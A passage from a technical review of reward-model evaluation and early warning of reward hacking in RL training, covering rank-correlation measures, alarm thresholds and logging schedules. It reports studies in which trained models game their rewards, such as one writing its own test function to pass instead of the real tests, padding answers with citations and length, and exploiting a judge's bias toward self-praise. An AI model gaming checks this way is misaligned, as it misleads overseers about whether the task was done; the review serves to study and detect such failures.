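The racing result was the only statistically significant improvement over cross-entropy and the only one that beat the default reward. The test was narrow, because the preferences came from lap times and the researchers learned a single weight, the reward for progress along the track. Soft-TAC set it to 7.0, compared with 1.0 in the default reward. In other races, Soft-TAC produced distinctly aggressive and timid drivers, but the aggressive ones didn't overtake significantly more than those trained on the default reward.

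### Generating a ranking of policies

Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, argue that pairs of trajectories are too coarse to separate a good reward from a moderately good one. Their Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC) generates a sequence of improving policies and checks whether the reward ranks them in that order. The data are pairs of trajectories with the same starting state, one preferred and one rejected. PPAC assumes that all the preferred trajectories come from one expert policy that is optimal under the true reward, and that all the rejected ones come from another single policy. It then works as follows:

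1. Estimate from the preferred trajectories how valuable each action is if the expert takes over afterwards.
2. Train a first policy to imitate the rejected trajectories.
3. Repeatedly multiply each action's probability by exp(expert value / α) and rescale, which moves the policy towards the expert.
4. Select K policies from this sequence, roughly evenly spaced in estimated value.
5. Run them from each starting state, rank them by their returns under the candidate reward, and average the Spearman correlation with their order in the sequence.

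Nobody has to rank the policies or train a policy on the candidate reward, but the last step requires a simulator or a safe way to run the policies.

The paper's claim that every exact update improves the policy from every state isn't true in general, because an action that is good for an expert can be bad for a beginner. Suppose a policy can take a safe path with a reward of 0.5, or a narrow bridge with a reward of 1 if it crosses correctly and 0 if it falls. It chooses each route half the time but crosses correctly only 1% of the time, so its average reward is 0.255. The expert always crosses the bridge, so the update favours the bridge. With α at 1, the updated policy takes the bridge 62% of the time but still crosses correctly less than 3% of the time, and its average reward falls to 0.205. Later updates bring it to the expert's level, but the first policies in the sequence are in the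 wrong order.

Wang and colleagues tested PPAC on DoorKey, a gridworld in which an agent fetches a key and opens a door, and on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot:

| Candidate reward | PPAC, DoorKey | PPAC, HalfCheetah | TAC, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1 |
| True reward with shaping | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Small bonus for a side goal | 0.64 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Large bonus for a side goal | 0.48 | 0.52 | 1 |
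| Constant (DoorKey) or random (HalfCheetah) | −0.94 | −0.93 | −1 |

The true reward scored almost 1, so the generated sequences were nearly in the right order on these tasks. PPAC also separated the rewards with side goals, which the TAC did not. However, the TAC was computed only on easy comparisons between a fully trained agent and a half-trained one. Muslimani and colleagues recommend ranking varied behaviours, and PPAC's intermediate policies supplied that variety. A fairer test would compute the TAC on the same policies.

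The researchers set the intended order of the five rewards by how they built them, not by how well policies trained on them performed. The constant reward's score is also odd, because a constant carries no information about the task. If the constant was positive, better policies would have collected less of it, because they finish DoorKey sooner.

### When better agreement gave worse behaviour

A robot study that predates both coefficients had already found rewards with good rank agreement that trained bad policies. Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024), in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, learned rewards from videos of simulated robots pushing three blocks into a goal zone. The videos showed three robot bodies, and the researchers then trained a fourth body on each learned reward. They also computed Kendall's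 tau between the learned and true returns of 400 test trajectories:

| Learned reward | Tau | Policy trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from preferences between videos | 0.80 | Good |
| XIRL, from successful videos only | 0.78 | Best |
| XIRL, from videos of mixed quality | 0.61 | Brought no block near the goal |
| Classifier that recognises finished tasks | 0.61 | Poor |
| XIRL-Buckets, from videos grouped by quality | 0.52 | Nearly as good as with the preference-based reward |

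XIRL, an earlier method, gives more reward the closer a video frame seems to be to a finished task. It learns this closeness by aligning videos in time, which assumes that they all end in success. When some videos end in failure, XIRL can give their final frames high reward as if they showed success. Mattson and colleagues think this is why the version trained on videos of mixed quality failed. Consistent with this, its reward rose at the end of a failed attempt. XIRL-Buckets avoids much of the problem by aligning only videos of similar quality.

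The true reward has a perfect rank correlation with itself, yet it also trained a worse policy than XIRL did with successful videos. It changes only when a block enters or leaves the goal zone, so it gives a policy little guidance on how to move a block there.

Mattson and colleagues explain that the correlation can be strong even if "a small and critical region of the state space is misidentified". In control tasks, repeated steps can make such local errors worse. Suppose a reward wrongly gives one point per step in a certain state. A demonstration that spends two steps in that state gains two points, which may not change its rank, but a policy that learns to stay there for 100 steps gains 100 points.

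Whether a ranking reveals such an error depends on which trajectories it includes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, use the TAC as their main measure of learned rewards for pandemic rules, insulin dosing and traffic control. They argue that training policies on these tasks takes too many resources, and that the TAC has the advantage of testing the order of all trajectories, not only the highest-ranked ones. But training optimises for the highest-ranked behaviour, and their 500 test trajectories came from policies trained on the *true* reward. A policy trained on the learned reward could behave in a way that none of those trajectories show, like the policy in Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic example that blocked the on-ramps.

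## Can rank agreement warn of trouble while training is under way?

Rank agreement might give an early warning, but no study appears to have shown that it does. There is good theoretical reason to expect the proxy reward and gold preferences to agree less before quality falls. However, researchers have tracked only a few correlations during training, without alarm thresholds or error rates, and a correlation can also fall when the reward has not become worse.

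### What an early warning has to show

After a run has failed, almost any statistic that moved beforehand can look like a signal. A convincing study would report:

1. an alarm threshold fixed before the run
2. an alarm that comes before gold quality falls
3. the lead time, meaning the number of training steps between the alarm and the fall, and how much it varies between runs
4. how often the alarm sounds in healthy runs, and how often it stays silent in runs that go wrong.

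No known study reports all four for Kendall's tau, Spearman's rho, reward accuracy or policy ranking accuracy. Liu and colleagues' conflict check begins before training and selects responses for labelling. The reversal that Stiennon and colleagues saw came after quality had declined.

False alarms are easy to overlook if most of the test runs fail. *EvalStop* (2026), a study of when to stop training jobs, includes a rule that stops every preference-training job. About 57% of its stops were correct, but only because about 60% of the jobs were exploiting their reward. Repeated checks also make a false alarm more likely. If a check has a 5% false alarm rate and a developer uses it 20 times per training run, 64% of healthy runs will have at least one false alarm, assuming the results are independent.

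### Why agreement might fall first

Checking the proxy reward on new responses requires gold labels, which can also show directly whether quality is falling. The rank correlation is therefore useful as a warning only if it falls before average quality does.

In an idealised case, it should. As the KL penalty β gets smaller, the optimal policy moves away from the base policy, and a standard identity gives the effect on quality:

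change in average gold score per unit of 1/β = covariance of proxy reward and gold score

The covariance is computed over the policy's current responses to a prompt and has the same sign as the Pearson correlation. Gold quality therefore rises while the correlation is positive, peaks when the correlation reaches zero, and falls when it is negative.

Suppose the proxy reward x follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy, and the gold score is x − 0.1x² plus independent noise, also with a standard deviation of 1. Higher proxy rewards go with better responses up to x = 5 and with worse ones beyond it:

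| Distance travelled towards the gold peak | Correlation | Share of the maximum gold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0% |
| 50% | 0.44 | 75% |
| 80% | 0.19 | 96% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 150% | −0.44 | 75% |

The gold score keeps rising until it peaks, but the correlation falls from the start. This gold curve has the same shape as the one Gao and colleagues fitted for best-of-n.

Real training only approximates this path, partly because an update on one prompt also changes the answers to others. Tau usually has the same sign as the covariance, but a few extreme rewards can make the covariance negative while tau stays positive. The steady decline also depends on the error growing gradually. If the policy suddenly finds a loophole that its earlier responses never exploited, the correlation may give no warning.

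### Fixed test sets and fresh samples

A fixed test set can't reveal this decline. A frozen reward model gives the same responses the same scores at every checkpoint, so its tau with the gold labels never changes. The policy's likelihoods for those responses do change, but they can mislead. Chen and colleagues found that policy ranking accuracy can keep rising while win rate falls.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why responses from the starting policy are a poor guide later in training. If a reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, the best fit for the starting policy's responses is generally not the best fit for later ones, even with unlimited data from the starting policy. *EvoRS* (2026) also recommends testing rewards on responses generated during training.

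A fixed set of responses is still useful for checking the gold standard. If judges relabel some of these responses at each checkpoint and their verdicts drift, a change in the correlation on fresh samples may be due to the judges.

### The range problem

Fresh samples have their own problem. Training often makes a policy's responses more alike in quality, and this lowers the correlation even if the reward is as accurate as before. If the proxy reward is the gold score plus independent error, then

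correlation = s / √(s² + e²)

where s is the standard deviation of the gold scores and e is that of the error. With e fixed at 1 and bell-shaped scores, the results are:

| Spread of true quality (s) | Pearson correlation | Tau | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 85% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 65% |

A developer who saw the correlation halve might stop the run, even though the reward's errors are exactly as large as before. The correlation is still positive, so in the idealised case further training would still help, though more slowly. An alarm triggered when the correlation nears zero is therefore safer than one triggered by a large drop.

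The range problem can also hide a real fault. If the spread of quality grew from 0.5 to 2 while the error grew from 1 to 4, the correlation would stay at 0.45.

Where judges give numerical gold scores, the remedy is to fit a line that predicts the proxy reward from the gold score. In all three rows of the table, the slope is 1 and the scatter around the line has a standard deviation of 1, which correctly indicates that the reward hasn't changed. Noise in the gold scores flattens the slope as the range shrinks, so this works best with several judgements per response. Where the labels are only preferences between pairs, two judges can label each pair independently. If the judges also agree with each other less often, the responses have probably become harder to tell apart.

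### Correlations across checkpoints

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports early measurements from policies trained on nine flawed rewards for traffic control, pandemic rules, insulin dosing and an Atari game. On five of the nine, more capable policies earned less true reward.

They then calculated the Pearson correlation between proxy and true reward at two checkpoints, one less than 1% of the way through training and the other where the proxy reward was highest. The correlation was lower at the later checkpoint but usually still high, and it was negative in only one of the four settings. Policies exploited the proxy even where the correlation was strongly positive.

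One possible reason is that the correlation partly measured luck. Light traffic could raise both rewards in the same simulator run, whatever the policy did, much as an easy prompt raises every response's score in a pooled correlation. Each estimate also came from only 30 runs, so a measured correlation of 0.8 is compatible with a true value between about 0.62 and 0.90. Two checkpoints can't show whether the correlation fell before the true reward did.

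Pan and colleagues also found that the true reward sometimes dropped abruptly as they increased the size of the policy's network. A smooth trend in smaller models can therefore be a poor guide to a larger one. But these drops were between separately trained policies, so they don't show how much warning a single training run would give.

In response, they proposed a detection task in which a monitor compares policies with a trusted one and must flag harmful policies with few false alarms. Their detectors measured how far a policy's actions differed from the trusted policy's. The detectors' AUC ranged from 45% to 89%, and every detector scored below 60% on at least one task.

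### A correlation that was near zero from the start

The closest thing to a continuous warning during training comes from a much newer study, *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026). Sahoo and Shenk trained Qwen3-8B to answer yes-or-no legal questions, with a reward based on counts of citations, legal terms and words, regardless of whether the answer was right. Accuracy fell from 50% to 7%, almost entirely because the model stopped giving an answer. Its responses grew until they hit the 256-token limit, which often left no room for the final answer.

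The Pearson correlation between the proxy and true rewards, calculated over a moving window of 128, stayed near zero throughout, so there was no decline to detect. Checking the correlation before training would have been enough to reject this reward. The running values were calculated only after the run, and no alarm threshold was set. The damage came early in the 476-step run: accuracy on held-out questions was 50% at step 15 and 33% at step 45.

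The true reward was also poorly suited to detecting this failure. It gave 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Before training, 50% of responses were right and 40% wrong, for an average reward of 0.10. Afterwards, about 7% were right and 4% wrong, for an average of 0.03. The average reward had barely changed even though accuracy had collapsed, and a correlation with that reward would be unlikely to detect the failure any better. A true reward used for monitoring should count a missing answer as a failure.

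Another diagnostic in the study scored how lawyerly a response looked. The score depended almost entirely on length, which the proxy also rewarded, so it rose close to its maximum as the model got worse. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a diagnostic has to be structurally independent of the proxy it monitors. They ran the experiment only once, with one random seed.

### A reward tracked through a whole run

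*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) gives the most detailed record of a reward's accuracy during training. The researchers trained a policy, Qwen3-1.7B, using a language model as the judge. The reward was the judge's estimate of the probability that a mathematical answer was correct. The judge had 27 billion parameters and a component trained to output probabilities for a set of options. For comparison, the researchers trained the same policy with an ordinary judge built on the same underlying model as the first judge.

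They calibrated both judges on 1,024 labelled answers from other models and then froze them. During training, they checked every response against the answer key without letting the result affect the reward. This produced 25,600 labelled on-policy samples per run:

| | Calibrated judge | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.956 | 0.943 |
| ECE | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Average reward minus true accuracy | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |
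| Ranked the correct answer first when only one of eight was correct | 59.3% | 52.3% |

The AUC pools answers from all the prompts, whereas the last row compares answers to the same problem. The calibrated judge also ranked correct answers above wrong ones more often in every other kind of mixed group, from those with two correct answers out of eight to those with seven.

In 57% of groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so there was no correct order to recover. Each training step had 32 groups, which left about 14 that could contribute to a within-prompt correlation. A plot of that correlation at each step would therefore be noisy, and the problems used to compute it would change as the policy improved.

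When the researchers trained only on problems that the starting policy mostly failed, the calibrated judge still ranked answers well, with an AUC of 0.89, but it overestimated how often they were correct. It gave an average probability of 0.28, while only 17% of the answers were correct.

The study shows that developers can track these statistics throughout training if they have an answer key. It doesn't show that the statistics can warn of trouble, because Agnihotri and Kapoor found no sign that the policy was exploiting either judge. They used only one seed per reward, and they work for the company that built the calibrated judge. The judges' different scores also made no clear difference to the policies, which solved 76.8% and 75.5% of test problems (p = 0.16).

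### Rank correlation with length

Some rank correlations don't need gold labels. *ODIN* compares the ranking of responses by reward with their ranking by length, which a developer can do at every training step with almost no extra compute.

The method trains a reward model with two outputs that share internal features and whose sum has to predict human preferences. One output is trained to correlate with length as strongly as possible, and the other is trained not to correlate with it. Developers then discard the length output and train the policy on the other. Although the training penalised only Pearson correlation with length, tau and rho also fell to about 0.01.

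The near-zero tau doesn't establish that the new reward model stopped favoring longer responses. The model agreed with people 82.4% of the time when they preferred the longer of two responses, but only 45.4% of the time when they preferred the shorter one. People preferred the longer response in 66% of the test pairs, so the new model must have scored the longer response higher in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the old model. A tau of zero within prompts would imply about 50%. The most likely explanation is that the reported tau pooled responses to different prompts, and that much of the preference for length within each prompt survived.

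A developer should therefore calculate this tau within prompts, on fresh samples. *ODIN* notes that the relationship between reward and length can keep changing during training as the responses change. A rising tau is a reason to look more closely but doesn't prove that something is wrong, since longer answers may be better. A low tau late in training can also be misleading. In Sahoo and Shenk's run, most responses ended up close to the token limit, so little variation in length was left to correlate with reward. Average length was the better signal in that run, rising from 136 tokens at step 5 to about 250 in the second half of training.

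### Why the timing is hard to predict

A measurement on the starting policy can't determine when trouble will begin. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) carried out 325 training runs on programming problems whose tests had a known loophole. In one version, the model could write its own test function and pass that instead of the real tests. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the model's attempts exploited the loophole.

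A policy that exploited the loophole more often at the start did not always reach onset sooner. The same starting policy reached onset at very different times when the researchers changed the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of attempts per problem. More attempts led to earlier onset, probably because the policy was more likely to find the loophole by chance and be rewarded for it. The timing of onset varied even between runs with identical settings.

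The researchers then built a simulator that tracks how likely the model is to solve, cheat on or fail each problem. They fitted it to ten runs of a small model and used it to predict onset in eight new training set-ups for a larger one. Its typical error for the median onset was 11.3%, and the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. That correlation compares rankings of training set-ups rather than responses, so it isn't evidence for the checks discussed here. Using five real runs of each set-up to predict the median of five others gave an error of 23.5%, which shows how much onset varies by chance. A lead time measured in one run may therefore be badly wrong for another.

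When reward hacking starts also depends on the error in the reward. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a known bias to a language-model judge by giving an extra half point to responses with a chosen feature, such as self-praise. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bias in six of eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478.

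The policy tended to exploit a feature sooner if that feature had accompanied good answers early in training. Across the six runs, the Spearman correlation between the strength of that association and the step at which exploitation began is −0.83. This is a problem for using rank agreement as a warning, because a bias toward a feature that accompanies good answers also makes the proxy agree better with the gold standard. Some of the runs that fail soonest could therefore start with relatively high agreement.

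### A logging schedule

A practical schedule would run quick measurements often and labelled checks less often. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) evaluated models every 300 steps on 2,000 unseen instructions and compared the whole distribution of rewards, because averages don't show differences among the highest rewards. In *EvalStop*, checking every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned compute, while checking every 30% saved less than 1%.

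For a run with 500 held-out prompts, the schedule could look like this:

| When | What to record |
|---|---|
| Before training | Eight base-policy responses per prompt, gold labels for a sample of them, and all alarm thresholds |
| Every 1% of training | For eight fresh responses per prompt: average reward, spread of rewards within prompts, average length, tau between reward and length, number of distinct responses, and KL divergence from the base policy |
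| Every 5% of training | Gold preferences for three comparisons per prompt: two random fresh responses with each other, one of them with a base-policy response, and the top-scoring response with a random one |
| After any sudden change in the cheap measurements | An extra labelled check, without waiting for the next one |

The three labelled comparisons measure reward accuracy, gold quality and errors at the top of the ranking. Two judges should label some of the pairs to check for the range problem, and the results should be broken down by kind of prompt. Twenty checks of 1,500 comparisons each require 30,000 judgements, so a stronger model would have to make most of them, with people reviewing a sample.

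A reasonable starting rule is to raise an alarm when reward accuracy on the random pairs, averaged over two successive checks, falls below 55%. Two checks cover 1,000 pairs, so the average has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Sampling noise would almost never trigger the alarm if true accuracy were 65%, and would rarely prevent it if true accuracy fell to 50%. In the idealised example, accuracy reaches 55% about 85% of the way to the gold peak. A single check is less reliable because it covers only 500 pairs, and a fall from 70% to 65% between two such checks is less than twice its standard error.

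### A test of the schedule

The biased judges from Wang and colleagues provide much of what is needed to test whether rank agreement can warn of trouble during training. Because the researchers added the bias themselves, they could record the reward with and without it. They dated the onset of hacking by the growing gap between the two rewards and the spread of the bias's favoured feature among high-scoring responses. To avoid relying on one arbitrary cutoff, they applied 12 pairs of thresholds chosen in advance and took the most common date.

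They then tested whether several detectors could find the onset from the responses and proxy scores alone. The best was a language-model agent, which dated all six onsets with errors of 4 to 82 steps. Two simpler monitors that judged each step separately missed three of the six. But the agent compared early and late responses in completed logs, so it dated failures afterwards rather than warning of them. The comparison also left out the two settings where no hacking occurred, so it gives no false alarm rate.

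A test of rank agreement could use the same kind of reward with these changes:

1. Train some policies on biased rewards and others on the clean reward, with several seeds and training set-ups for each.
2. Set the alarm threshold on one group of runs, then test it on new runs with different biases.
3. Calculate each alarm using only the data available at that step.
4. Date the damage by a sustained fall in gold quality, and report the lead time for every run.
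5. Include healthy runs in which the responses become very similar in quality, since these are the likeliest to cause false alarms.

The number of healthy runs limits how low a false alarm rate the test can establish. If the alarm never goes off in 20 healthy runs, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 14%. With 60 such runs, the upper limit is about 5%. The runs in *SimHack* took about 28 GPU-hours each, so 60 healthy and 60 faulty runs of similar size would take around 3,400 GPU-hours, not counting the labels.

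The test should also compare the correlation with simpler alarms based on response length, KL divergence and gold quality. If a slowdown in gold quality gains gives warning just as early with the same number of labels, there is no reason to monitor the correlation as well.
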